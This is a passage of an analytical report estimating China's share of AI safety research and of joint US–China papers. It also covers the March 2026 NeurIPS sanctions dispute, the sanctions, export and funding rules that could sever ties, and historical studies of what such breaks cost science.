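Chinese researchers led four papers on general fairness and four on graph-based systems, which represent data as networks. The world literature on general fairness is more than eight times as large as that on graph-based systems. China therefore contributes a substantial share of the work on graph-based systems but very little of the work on general fairness, a difference that isn't visible from China's output alone.

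The mix can also make China's share of the world's papers seem to differ between topics when it doesn't. About half of China's papers on bias are about language models and about a quarter are about recommender systems, but China's share of the world's papers is around 17% in both areas.

The same problem affects Concordia AI's finding on interpretability. If interpretability made up 5% of frontier safety papers both in China and elsewhere, China's share of the world's interpretability papers would equal its share of all frontier safety papers. Interpretability research would then be scarce everywhere, not just in China. Showing that China is weak in interpretability would require the equivalent figure for other countries, which Concordia AI's dataset doesn't cover.

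### Estimating China's share of each line

In ETO's newest count, China accounts for 12% of AI safety papers and 25% of all AI papers, which gives a starting point for estimating its share of each area of safety research. Its share might fall between those figures in an area that draws on its strengths, and could be well below 12% in one where it has little interest.

The bias study suggests that China's share could differ widely between robustness, interpretability, evaluation and alignment. Within a single part of the field, its share ranges from 1.3% to 17.4%, and a statistical test in *Whose fairness?* shows that chance alone is very unlikely to explain the differences in which topics countries study. Assuming the average share of 12% for all four areas could therefore produce large errors.

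Robustness is the area where China's share is most likely to be above average, because much of the older research concerns computer vision, a Chinese strength. Such work appears to have been important before chatbots. In its 2017–2022 edition, ETO gave five examples of prominent and fast-growing clusters of safety research. Two were robustness topics: data poisoning (corrupting a model's training data) and out-of-distribution detection (recognizing inputs unlike anything in that data). The others were explainable machine learning, algorithmic fairness and gender bias.

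A reasonable range for China's share of robustness papers is 12% to 25%, assuming the share is no lower than in AI safety overall and no higher than in AI overall. China's 12% share of all safety papers also limits how high its robustness share could be. If robustness made up a third of ETO's safety papers and China had 25% of those, its share of the rest would have to be only 5.5%. That is possible, but a robustness share far above 25% would leave China with almost none of the rest. Missing affiliations loosen this limit somewhat.

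For evaluation, the closest comparison is research on bias in language models. Like evaluators of other risks, bias researchers spend much of their time measuring how a model behaves and trying to change the result. China's share of that research, 17.2%, is based on only 26 of 151 papers. If those 151 were a random sample of a larger literature, the true share could be from about 11% to 23%. The range of 12% to 25% therefore fits evaluation too, with 17% as the best guess.

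*Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) lends this some support. It ranks the United States first and China second in research on large language models for every year from 2019 to 2024. Major topics in both countries included reasoning, more efficient ways to adapt a model to a new task, and hallucination, the tendency of models to produce false statements. Because Chinese researchers work on language models in large numbers and have some of the same concerns about reliability, a very low share of evaluation is unlikely. But the ranking covers all language-model papers and doesn't show how many test for dangerous behaviour.

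Paper counts also measure evaluation less well than the other lines of research, because so many evaluation results appear elsewhere. Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tests models independently and publishes updates as reports. Chinese companies have to test their chatbots for forbidden content and discrimination when they register them with the government, but little of that testing is likely to become a paper. American companies publish many safety tests in the documents that accompany a new model. The papers alone don't show which country's contribution is undercounted more.

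China's share of alignment research is harder to estimate because the field combines two kinds of work in which its share could be very different. Some papers propose practical training methods, which resemble other work on language models. Others discuss what values a system should have, or what it would mean for a system to share people's goals. The closest comparison for this conceptual work is general fairness, where researchers develop definitions that others then apply. China led only 1.3% of the papers in that area. If alignment papers were split evenly between the two kinds, and China had the same shares as in the bias study, its share would be about 9%. If nearly all were practical, it would be about 17%. It could be higher still if China did as well as in AI generally, which gives a range of 9% to 25%. This estimate is the least certain of the three because it depends on an analogy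 with a different subject and an assumed division of the field.

A similar calculation for interpretability would be little more than a guess. Concordia AI's finding is about large models, while much of the literature on explainable machine learning is about small ones, such as image classifiers and models that predict medical outcomes. China might have a large share of that older literature and a small share of the newer work on how language models function internally, or the reverse.

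All three ranges are probably too low for papers written in 2026. In Hung's count, China's share of all AI publications rose from 17% in 2015 to 36% in 2025, when the American share was 12%. Chinese safety output has also grown quickly, so current shares are more likely to fall in the upper half of each range. Excluding bias research would raise the shares only slightly. If bias made up a quarter of ETO's safety papers and China had about 9% of it, China's share of the remaining safety papers would be 13% instead of 12%.

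### How much of each line is joint?

Research on bias also provides a direct count of joint papers, which helps check the estimate of 2% for safety as a whole. *Whose fairness?* covers 692 papers, of which 389 had American authors, 60 had Chinese authors and 13 had both. The joint papers were 1.9% of the total, 3% of the American papers and 22% of the Chinese ones.

Germany also has 60 papers in the study, 14 of them joint with the United States, so researchers in China worked with Americans almost exactly as often as researchers in Germany did. Politics may have prevented some US–China papers on bias, but it doesn't seem to have pushed collaboration below the level of a close American ally. Britain worked with the United States much more often, on 29 of its 79 papers.

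The Chinese side led some of the joint work. At least four of the 13 joint papers had a first author in China, since only nine of China's 60 papers had a first author elsewhere.

If Chinese and American researchers stopped writing papers together, the Americans would have more partners to turn to. They wrote 17 papers on bias with colleagues in Canada, and others with colleagues in Britain and Germany. After the United States, China's most frequent partners were Britain, with five joint papers, and Hong Kong and Italy, with three each. These numbers are small enough that a few more papers could change the order. The study's sources also over-represent English-language literature, so it may miss Chinese work on bias with partners elsewhere in Asia.

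These numbers give a collaboration intensity of 8.5% by ASPI's measure (13 divided by 153). The figure for AI as a whole is 13%, though that is probably inflated. Researchers who study bias may therefore collaborate across this border a little less than other AI researchers.

These two intensities give a range for the other lines. If the United States has 21% of the papers in a line, as it does in ETO's count of safety research, and China has between 9% and 25%, then between 1% and 3% of the papers should be joint. Doubling the American share to 42% would raise the upper end only to about 4%, because the formula takes a square root. However, the calculation assumes that researchers in every line are about equally likely to work with the other country, so it can't show whether, for instance, specialists in robustness collaborate more than specialists in alignment.

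The table below collects these estimates and includes measured figures for research on bias as a comparison. The Chinese shares include joint papers. Interpretability has no figures, because any range would be a guess.

| Line of research | Chinese share | Joint US–China share | Source | Years | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 12–25% | 1–3% | Estimate from ETO's totals | 2019–2024 | Low |
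| Interpretability | | | | | |
| Evaluation | 12–25%, best guess 17% | 1–3% | Estimate from ETO's totals and *Whose fairness?* | 2019–2024 for the range, 2015–2026 for the best guess | Low |
| Alignment | 9–25% | 1–3% | Estimate from ETO's totals and *Whose fairness?* | 2019–2024 for the upper end, 2015–2026 for the lower | Very low |
| AI bias, for comparison | 8.7% | 1.9% | Count in *Whose fairness?* | 2015–2026 | Medium |

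## Which rules could cut the ties, and what happened when a conference tried?

In March 2026 NeurIPS barred submissions from every institution on a broad set of US sanctions lists, which included Huawei and other large Chinese technology companies. Four days later it apologised and narrowed the rule. By then Chinese scientific bodies had called for a boycott, and one had cut off funding, which it did not restore after the apology. US law did not require most of the ban. Sanctions, export controls and funding rules could do more lasting damage, although the American rules still allow a good deal of open academic work.

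### Five days in March

On 23 March the NeurIPS Foundation, a nonprofit registered in California, published its handbook for authors. This was the first time the conference had explicitly tied submissions to US sanctions, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The foundation wrote that it could not provide "services", including reviewing, editing and publishing papers, to people representing sanctioned institutions. To show which institutions it meant, it linked to a search tool run by the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that enforces sanctions.

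The tool covered dozens of Chinese organisations, including the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk. The Wire China understood the rule to also exclude these organisations' collaborators. On that reading, one co-author at Huawei would have made a paper from Tsinghua and Stanford ineligible.

The China Computer Federation (CCF), the country's professional society for computer scientists, responded on Wednesday by asking Chinese researchers to stop reviewing for NeurIPS and submitting papers to it. It also threatened to remove NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences if the organisers did not correct the rule, *Guangming Daily* reported. Chinese universities use that list in promotions and performance reviews. The Chinese Association of Automation made a similar appeal to its members, according to the AFP story *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (The Star, 2026).

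By Thursday researchers were resigning. Two from the Chinese company Tencent turned down senior roles at the conference, according to Caixin Global. Outside China, Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, announced that she would not referee any papers, although the rule did not affect her. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) also describes calls to move the foundation out of US jurisdiction. That Thursday, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest body for scientists and engineers, accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony" into academic exchange, according to Tang's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (2026).

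On Friday 27 March, CAST stopped accepting applications for money to attend NeurIPS 2026. Soon afterwards, Eduardo Baptista of Reuters reported, NeurIPS announced on X that it had published the restrictions by mistake. The organisers' apology is still on the conference's homepage, *The Fortieth Annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems* (2026). They blame a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, and say they never meant to go beyond their legal obligations.

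### The lists that NeurIPS confused

OFAC's search tool covers several lists with very different legal effects. The strictest is the list of Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons, or SDNs. The US government freezes the assets of those on it, and Americans may not do business with them or provide them with services. Another list names companies that the Treasury links to China's military and surveillance industries. Americans may not trade these companies' publicly listed shares, but the list does not restrict academic services. The Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports, is not an OFAC list, but news reports often mentioned it alongside them.

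| List | Agency | Main restriction | Chinese examples | Position at NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDN list | Treasury (OFAC) | Almost all dealings, including services | About 873 entities, according to Tang | Barred under both versions of the rule |
| Chinese military-industrial companies (non-SDN) | Treasury (OFAC) | Trade in listed securities | Huawei, SMIC | Barred on 23 March, accepted from 27 March |
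| Entity List | Commerce | Exports of controlled goods and technology | Huawei, Harbin Institute of Technology, Beihang University | Not a bar in itself |

An AI-generated summary attached to Caixin Global's article also confused the two lists, placing Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC on the SDN list. If they were on it, the corrected rule would still exclude them. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), a detailed analysis of the dispute, places both companies on the securities list instead, which fits the organisers' account of their mistake.

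The corrected rule, NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, bars SDNs and anyone the conference "reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with an SDN". The conference accepts papers from institutions that appear only on other OFAC lists. The organisers still have some discretion over who counts as "affiliated", for instance when a company on the SDN list funds a university laboratory.

### Is peer review a service?

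The foundation's legal duty depends partly on whether refereeing a paper counts as a service to its author, which no court has directly decided. US sanctions law exempts information and informational materials. That clearly helps a finished paper, but it is less clear whether the exemption covers refereeing and editing while the paper is still changing.

The closest precedents suggest that OFAC would be tolerant, but they don't settle the matter. In 2004 OFAC reversed a ruling that would have made journals ask for permission to edit papers from embargoed countries such as Iran and Cuba. But that decision concerned researchers living in those countries, while the SDN list names particular people and institutions. In a 2024 settlement, *GPE v. OFAC*, the agency accepted that letting sanctioned people speak at a public conference was not a prohibited service. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy*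 notes that the settlement set strict conditions, including bans on payment and technical assistance. Refereeing involves more back-and-forth than listening to a talk, so a cautious lawyer could reasonably advise against reviewing an SDN's paper.

A similar dispute in 2019 was settled more securely. After the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, the IEEE, a large engineering society based in New York, stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers for its journals. The CCF protested then too. The IEEE lifted the restriction within days, after the Commerce Department clarified that export controls did not cover peer review.

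In 2026 NeurIPS changed its reading of the law, but OFAC issued no comparable clarification. The organisers could tighten the rule again if their lawyers became more nervous or OFAC enforced sanctions more strictly. Yasser Roudi, a physicist at King's College London, told The Transmitter that the conference should at least disclose whether it had asked OFAC for a waiver.

### Who can cause a split, and how fast?

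None of these steps needed a new law. A nonprofit and its lawyers excluded a group of Chinese companies by publishing a web page, and a professional society called a boycott two days later. CAST has close ties to the Chinese Communist Party, but its measures were funding decisions, and Chinese researchers could still legally submit papers.

It is harder to say why NeurIPS backed down. CAST announced its funding cut only shortly before the apology, which left little time to get the legal advice the correction needed, so the cut alone can hardly explain it. The CCF's boycott call had been public for two days, and researchers outside China were also objecting. The organisers may simply have noticed that the link was wrong, though the protests surely prompted them to check it.

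China's large share of the conference's papers gave the boycott force, but estimates of that share conflict. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* attributes 12–15% of accepted papers to institutions in mainland China. The Wire China cites an analysis by AI World, which tracks the industry, in which China overtook the United States in papers presented in 2025 and Tsinghua replaced Google as the top contributor. Both can be right only if they count papers differently, because otherwise the American share would also have to be below 15%. Even the lower estimate means about 630 to 790 papers from Chinese institutions that year.

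*The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* argues that losing reviewers would have hurt more than losing papers, since a conference can accept a larger share of submissions but can't easily replace reviewers. NeurIPS had 21,921 technical reviewers for 21,575 submissions in 2025 (NeurIPS, 2025). Suppose that Chinese institutions supplied 15% of both. If all their researchers left, the number of papers per reviewer wouldn't change. If those researchers refused to review but kept submitting, everyone else's load would rise by about 18%. A complete boycott would therefore put less strain on reviewing than a boycott of reviewing alone, except that experienced area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, are hard to replace at short notice.

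A complete boycott and the original ban would both have affected safety research, but the ban was narrower. A boycott would bring the second grade of severance, the end of shared conferences, to one of the field's most important meetings. The ban would have kept certain companies out of the conference and discouraged joint papers with them, but those papers could still have appeared elsewhere.

### After the apology

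CAST's *Statement* (2026) redirected the travel money to Chinese conferences and to international ones that "respect the rights and interests of Chinese scholars". It also barred applicants for CAST-funded projects from listing NeurIPS 2026 papers among their representative achievements. CAST said that it would still accept the papers' academic influence if the relevant Chinese societies judged them fairly, so the rule reduced the value of a NeurIPS paper to a Chinese researcher without removing it. Some reports nevertheless described the rule as a refusal to recognise the papers at all.

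CAST kept this position after the apology. The submission deadline was 6 May, according to NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026), so researchers had less than six weeks to decide. One researcher at a Chinese university told The Wire China that he was undecided, partly because his co-authors in different regions and companies had different constraints. A former area chair said that many of his peers had decided not to submit because they feared that submitting would look "politically incorrect" and harm their careers. These are anonymous accounts from a few people, and it is still unclear how many Chinese researchers stayed away.

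China does not appear to have withdrawn from the conference altogether. The organisers' homepage lists a Peking University researcher among the tutorial chairs, and someone from the Chinese company Ant Group helps run the evaluations and datasets track, which is particularly relevant to safety. Liu Tie-Yan, the head of Beijing's Zhongguancun Academy, is due to give an invited talk in Sydney on 8 December. He is the first serving scholar at a mainland Chinese university or research institute to give one at the main venue, according to NetEase's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026). Still, the participation of one invited speaker and a few organisers is weak evidence of what thousands of ordinary authors did.

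The CCF does not seem to have carried out its threat to delist NeurIPS so far. An undated Shanghai Jiao Tong University page, *CCF推荐的国际学术会议 (软件工程 + 人工智能)*, lists the 2026 submission deadlines and still puts NeurIPS in the CCF's top rank. This is weak evidence, because the university may not have updated the page.

Delisting might also matter less than the CCF's threat implied. Over the past year the CCF downgraded another large AI conference, IJCAI, from A to B in its rankings. Chinese researchers still submitted more than 4,000 papers to the August 2026 meeting, over 60% of the total, according to *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* on the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网). Leiphone concludes that people may have overestimated the influence of the CCF's ranks. That follows only if most authors knew about the downgrade before they submitted, and the article doesn't show that they did. A lower rank is also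 a milder signal than a call for a boycott on patriotic grounds.

The other leading conferences can't yet provide a clear test of the dispute's effect, because their 2026 papers were due before it began. Researchers submitted papers for ICLR, held in April, months before the dispute, and ICML's deadline was in January. Mainland China accounted for about 44% of the contribution from the top 50 institutions at ICLR, according to the South China Morning Post. Both conferences face the same American legal constraints as NeurIPS if US nonprofits run them, and NeurIPS describes its corrected rule as consistent with those of the IEEE and the Association for Computing Machinery.

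The dispute's longer-term effect may be on conferences in China. In the two weeks after it, CAST and other national bodies approached the organisers of Chinese AI conferences to discuss how to make the conferences more competitive, according to a scientist who helps run one and spoke to The Wire China. Lijun Wu, a Chinese member of the NeurIPS 2026 organising committee, wrote on social media that Chinese researchers "cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others". If the best Chinese work gradually moved to domestic conferences, the two communities could reach the second grade of severance without a formal ban. Western researchers could still attend and read the papers, but fewer probably would.

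### American rules as they stand

Sanctions could cause the most abrupt break of any existing American rules. The Treasury can add an institution to the SDN list without a vote in Congress. If it listed a major Chinese university, NeurIPS's current rule would require the conference to reject that university's papers, and other American conferences would probably do the same. The university would face the first two grades of severance at once. The third grade would be less likely, because the exemption for informational materials would still protect much of the access to finished papers.

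Export controls apply to goods and technology even when the recipient is not under sanctions. They could in principle stop a good deal of scientific exchange, but the Export Administration Regulations exclude fundamental research, defined as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions on commercial or security grounds. Technology that arises from such research is exempt if the researchers intend to publish it. The regulations also separately exclude material that is already public.

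A researcher in Boston can therefore send a colleague in Beijing the draft of a jailbreak study they mean to publish. The Boston researcher might need a licence to send controlled chips or a company's proprietary technology, and could lose the exclusion if her sponsor had the right to block publication. Even inside the United States, giving controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export.

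Ending the exclusion for fundamental research would bring about the first grade, because co-authors share unpublished results all the time and joint papers would become legally risky. Ending the exclusion for public material would come close to the third grade, at least for American work going to China. Both exclusions are in regulations, not a statute, so the Commerce Department could change them faster than Congress could pass a law. However, a ban on sharing published work would face serious constitutional objections.

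University researchers don't need the US–China science agreement to write papers together. The two governments signed it in 1979, and in December 2024 they extended a narrower version for five years. It now covers basic research between government agencies and excludes critical and emerging technologies, the American term for a group of fields that includes AI. Its lapse would not by itself bring about any of the three grades, but it would remove a sign of official approval that may reassure cautious universities.

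Research-security rules, which set conditions on public funding, could do more to cut ties. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bars members of "malign foreign talent recruitment programs" from federal research awards. Such programmes typically pay researchers to transfer knowledge or take on undisclosed posts. The act largely protects ordinary publishing and attendance at international conferences, so it restricts some double appointments but doesn't ban joint papers.

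The proposed SAFE Research Act would have gone much further. It would have denied federal science funding to researchers who had recently collaborated with institutions linked to China or certain other countries, and it counted co-authorship as collaboration. The House of Representatives included it in its version of the 2026 defence act, but Congress left it out of the final act, which became law in December 2025. Congress passes a defence act every year, so the proposal could return.

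A rule of this kind would lead directly to the first grade of severance. By the rough estimate above, about a tenth of American safety papers have a Chinese-affiliated co-author. A professor with one such paper could lose the funding for all her other work, so even researchers who rarely work with Chinese co-authors would have a strong reason to stop.

Uncertainty about the rules already discourages some contact. Ren Mengye of New York University, the communications chair of NeurIPS in 2025, told The Wire China that people worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. A computer scientist at an American public university said he was careful about contact with Chinese colleagues even though all his research was public.

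### Chinese rules

China has also required licences since 2020 to export certain AI technologies, including algorithms that recommend content to users, and it added further export controls in October 2026. The main worry for safety researchers is losing access to Chinese open-weight models, but companies can apparently still release these, according to Concordia AI's assessment.

If China started requiring licences for open releases, the result would be a partial version of the third grade, and Western researchers would fall behind as newer models came out. Published papers are harder to withdraw, but licensing could affect joint work if officials treated the unpublished code and data that co-authors share as exports.

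Limits on travel would cause the second grade. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. In March 2026, during the NeurIPS dispute, ThreatCluster's *China's AI Talent Exodus Sparks Boycott of US Conference Amid Sanctions Dispute* (2026), an automated summary of press coverage, linked the dispute to reported restrictions by Beijing. The evidence for travel limits is thin and mostly concerns prominent people in industry, so it doesn't show that China generally prevents university researchers from going abroad.

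Foreign visa rules may currently keep more Chinese researchers away from conferences. At IJCAI in Bremen, Germany, China had the most registrations, 669 to Germany's 667, but Leiphone's reporter saw far fewer Chinese participants. An Bo, a programme committee leader, blamed much of the absence on visa refusals at Germany's consulate in Guangzhou. The organisers are considering changes to the 2027 programme in Kyoto to help more Chinese researchers take part.

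## What did earlier breaks in scientific exchange cost?

Earlier breaks did the most harm to scientists who had relied heavily on the other side. After 1914, American biochemists, who had depended on German research, published about a third fewer papers relative to American biologists. The US government's investigations of scientists' ties to China after 2018 had smaller effects. Citations to the exposed researchers' work fell by about 6–10%. For AI safety, a rough calculation suggests that readers outside China would lose about 1.5% of the literature if joint US–China papers ended, and about 10.5% if they also lost access to all other Chinese work.

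The historical figures come from natural experiments, in which an outside event affects some researchers much more than other, similar ones. Economists compare how the output of the two groups changed. If the more affected group's output falls by 5% while the comparison group's rises by 5%, the estimated effect is a drop of about 10%. This method filters out whatever affected both groups equally, such as a pandemic. But it doesn't show how much science as a whole lost, because part of the gap may exist because the event raised the comparison group's output.

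### Cut off from the other side's papers

The First World War split Western science into two camps, the Allies and the Central Powers led by Germany. Allied scientists prolonged the split with a boycott that officially ended only in 1926. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) measures one effect, slower delivery of journals, using the date stamps that Harvard's librarians put on them when they arrived. A German chemistry journal took about 26 days to arrive before the war, about 500 days in 1917 and about 100 days in the early 1920s.

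Conferences nearly stopped too. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914 but only seven between 1915 and 1918. After the war, the organisers of the main mathematics congress did not invite Germans in 1920 or 1924. The break therefore combined the second grade of severance with much of the third.

The share of scientists' references that went to new work from the enemy camp soon fell by about 85%, relative to the share that went to work from their own country. They went on citing the enemy's prewar papers much as before, which suggests that they mostly didn't know about the newer ones, rather than avoiding them out of hostility. The titles of papers from the two camps also became less alike. Scientists in neutral countries showed no similar change in either citations or titles.

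Iaria and colleagues measured the effect on output by comparing fields that had relied on leading research from the enemy camp with fields that had relied on leading research from home. Before the war, 32% of American biochemists' citations of leading research went to the enemy camp, mostly to Germany, compared with 6% for American biologists. After 1914, the biochemists' annual output of papers fell by 33% relative to the biologists'. Italian physicists had been among the most dependent on the enemy camp, and their output fell by an estimated 55% relative to a field that relied only on home for its leading research.

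Losing access to the best research did the most damage. Scientists who had relied on the most cited 1% of foreign papers lost about twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3% or 5%. The more productive half of scientists also lost far more output in absolute terms than the other half. Scientists cut off from leading research produced less work worthy of a Nobel nomination and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents.

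The decline remains after excluding chemists, who did much of the weapons work, and after adjusting for each country's war deaths. These checks address the concern that the war caused the decline by disrupting research in other ways. It is harder to separate the effect of late journals from that of cancelled conferences and lost personal contacts, because all of these happened at once. By 1927, German journals were reaching Harvard almost as quickly as before the war, but the affected scientists still hadn't caught up by 1930, so restoring access to papers apparently did not undo the damage quickly.

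### Losing co-authors

The closest modern parallel to the first grade of severance began in 2018. In August the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, asked universities to look into undisclosed foreign funding. By July 2021 the known cases involved 214 scientists, and about 90% of the cases concerned China. In November 2018 the Justice Department started the China Initiative, a programme of investigations and prosecutions meant to stop economic espionage, but many of its cases were about researchers who had not disclosed Chinese posts or income. The department ended the programme in early 2022. *The China Initiative must end* (Thorp, 2022), an editorial by the editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, argued that the programme had produced little or no evidence of stolen trade secrets.

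Joint papers remained legal throughout, but working with Chinese colleagues became riskier and involved more paperwork. In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on American life scientists. They compared 35,140 who had written papers with someone in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 whose foreign co-authors had all been elsewhere. After 2018, the first group's output of biomedical papers fell by only 2.1% relative to the second, but citations to those papers fell by 10.1%.

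The scientists did not make up for the lost Chinese collaborations by working more with other countries. In interviews, several said they had lost access to laboratories, machines and students in China, and some had changed their research topics. The fall in citations may mean that the work became worse or that other scientists became less willing to cite it. The study covers only three years after the investigations began, two of them during the pandemic, but the decline was already visible in 2019.

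*Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) compared 23,662 researchers in China who had worked closely with American co-authors and had no European ones with 17,858 who had worked closely with Europeans and had no American co-authors. After 2018, the group with American co-authors published about 1% fewer papers than expected, but its papers in top journals fell by about 9% and its citations by 6%.

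These researchers found co-authors in other countries about as fast as they lost American ones, but the replacements had weaker citation records. The losses were largest for the most cited Chinese researchers and in fields that Americans dominated. This fits the evidence from the First World War, since leading scientists are harder to replace than average ones.

The study also estimated how much an American co-author contributes. If each author on a team of four contributes equally, a Chinese researcher who loses the team's one American should lose a quarter of a paper. The actual drop in top-journal papers was about four times as large as this rule predicts, roughly as if no joint paper could have gone ahead without its American author. Some of the excess may reflect other harm from the same policies, such as difficulty in starting new projects with Americans.

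Aghion and colleagues estimate that the lost collaborations reduced China's total number of papers by about 4% and its papers in top journals by about 20%. They still call the overall effect modest because Chinese output kept growing quickly. The estimates are rough because they apply results from researchers with unusually strong American ties to the rest of China's researchers. Aghion and colleagues note that a similar study by Li and Wang (2024) found a considerably smaller effect on Chinese researchers.

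### Losses without a ban

Some of the damage started before the investigations. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) dates the rise in tension to 2016, when anti-Chinese rhetoric became prominent in the US presidential campaign. The study used names to infer which researchers and students were ethnically Chinese. From 2016 to 2019, ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States published about 8% fewer papers than similar colleagues and were 10% more likely to stop publishing. The drop was about as large among those without professional ties to China as among those with them.

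Fewer Chinese students also came to the United States. Flynn and colleagues studied CVs that researchers had posted online and found that, compared with other students, ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter an American doctoral programme. The decline was steeper for graduates of top universities. Many went to other English-speaking countries instead. Ethnically Chinese graduates of American universities also became 4% less likely to take their first job in the United States. People who post their CVs online tend to be more successful than average, so these percentages may not apply to all students.

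Flynn and colleagues attribute these changes mainly to perceived hostility, because the changes began before the main government measures and affected people whom those measures did not target. Earlier research had found no rise in visa refusals for Chinese students. Application data may also support this explanation. After 2016, Chinese applications fell sharply relative to other applications at a university in a Republican-leaning state, but did not fall at one in a Democratic-leaning state. This compares only two universities, so it is weak evidence on its own.

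Scientists can also lose funding. In *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) matched 6,926 American scientists who had often written with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 whose foreign collaborators were all from other countries. From 2019, the first group received 17.5% less federal funding a year than the second. By the end of 2021, 92% of the first group were still publishing, compared with 95% of the second, and those who had stopped were concentrated in fields that included engineering and computing.

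Many of these scientists changed topics. On average this helped, since those who stayed with their old research had a significant shortfall in federal funding, while those who moved furthest from it did not. But changing topics did not help junior scientists, scientists of Asian descent, or those in the most exposed fields, such as nanotechnology and digital hardware. Scientists who switched also tended to be cited less in their new areas.

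These studies all cover tension between governments at peace. Flynn and colleagues also cite Ganguli and Waldinger (2023), who found that Russia's 2022 invasion reduced the productivity of Ukrainian scientists. That finding is a poor guide to how much ending exchange would harm research, because Ukrainian scientists were living through a war.

### Some scientists gain

A break in exchange also removes competitors. The best evidence comes from a case where exchange suddenly increased. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, about 30% of them to the United States, according to a 2012 NBER research summary. Borjas and Doran's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* compares American mathematicians whose research overlapped with the Soviets' to those whose research did not.

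The first group became less productive and wrote fewer outstanding papers, and more of them moved to lower-ranked universities or stopped publishing. The Soviet arrivals' work made up for the lost output, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that they greatly increased the total amount of mathematics. This is probably because the number of university posts and journal pages did not grow much, so the newcomers largely displaced others.

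If the same thing happened in reverse, some American researchers would gain from a break with China. They would face fewer rivals for jobs and conference places, and federal money that no longer went to scientists with Chinese co-authors would presumably go to someone else. But readers would benefit only if the replacement papers were about as good. These gains are also a reason to be careful with the other studies, because the exposed group's loss looks bigger when the comparison group gains.

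AI safety is probably less crowded in this sense than mathematics was in the 1990s. NeurIPS is growing quickly, so a Chinese paper doesn't necessarily take a place from an American one. University posts are scarcer, so the comparison with mathematics may hold better for them.

### How far this carries over to AI

The largest historical effect dates from a time when papers travelled by ship. An American safety researcher can read a preprint from Beijing on the day it appears, and could still do so after the first two grades of severance. The losses after 1914 are therefore mainly a guide to the third grade. They may overstate the damage even there, because people can pass a digital file across a border much more easily than a bound journal. But a delay of 100 days would matter more today, because AI companies replace their best models within months.

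Free access also doesn't guarantee that people find the papers that matter. Iaria and colleagues say the main difficulty with access is now picking out the leading research from the millions of papers published each year. Conferences and foreign colleagues help with this.

Flynn and colleagues found some evidence that Chinese researchers made less use of some leading American work after 2016, even though they still had general access to American journals. They measured how often research teams in China cited American papers, using British papers as a comparison. The American share of references fell by 1.4 percentage points relative to the British share, and by 3.2 points for recent papers among the most cited 1% in their field. Politics may have influenced whom the teams chose to cite, but that would not easily explain the larger drop for recent leading work.

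American teams kept citing Chinese papers about as often as before, compared with British teams. The Chinese researchers who had relied most on American papers did not publish significantly less by 2019. That second finding seems to conflict with the results of Aghion and colleagues, but the exposed group in their study had lost co-authors, and their data run to 2021. Both results could be right if losing a collaborator harms a researcher's work more than reading fewer American papers does.

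The studies of the China Initiative are a better guide to the first grade, although neither is about AI. Life scientists often need a partner's samples or equipment, but much AI safety research needs only computing power and a model that anyone can download, so an American team could more easily finish a project alone. The losses might be smaller in AI for that reason, and they would show up sooner because AI papers take less time to appear.

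China has also become more important to science since these data were collected. It overtook the United States as the largest producer of scientific articles around 2020 and now publishes almost twice the American share, according to the Quincy Institute's *U.S.-China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*. American researchers would probably lose more from a break now than they did in 2019.

### A rough estimate for readers outside China

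None of these percentages can be applied directly to AI safety. A simple formula at least shows which quantities matter:

Loss = j(1 − r) + c(1 − a)

The first part covers joint papers, where j is their share of all safety papers and r is the fraction of that work the American side would still write without Chinese co-authors. The second part covers other Chinese papers, where c is their share of all safety papers and a is the fraction that readers outside China could still get.

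About 3% of NeurIPS papers have both American and Chinese authors, and about 12% of safety papers have a Chinese-affiliated author, which leaves about 9% with Chinese but no American authors. If American researchers would still write half of the joint papers, they would lose 1.5% of the literature (3% × 0.5) if only joint work ended. If all access ended, they would also lose the 9%, or 10.5% in total.

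| What happens | r | a | Safety papers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint papers end, and Americans still write half of them | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5% |
| Joint papers end, and Americans write none of them | 0 | 1 | 3% |
| Joint papers end, and outsiders miss a tenth of other Chinese work | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.4% |
| Joint papers end, and access falls as much as citations did after 1914 | 0.5 | 0.15 | about 9% |
| All access ends, and Americans still write half of the joint papers | 0.5 | 0 | 10.5% |
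| All access ends, and Americans write none of the joint papers | 0 | 0 | 12% |

The value of r is an assumption. The Chinese researchers whom Aghion and colleagues studied seem to have replaced almost none of their lost joint work, which would put their r near zero. The American life scientists Jia studied did not replace theirs through other foreign partners either. AI researchers may replace more because they need less special equipment and the Americans among them have many other possible partners. But even if r were zero, the loss from ending joint papers alone would be at most 3%.

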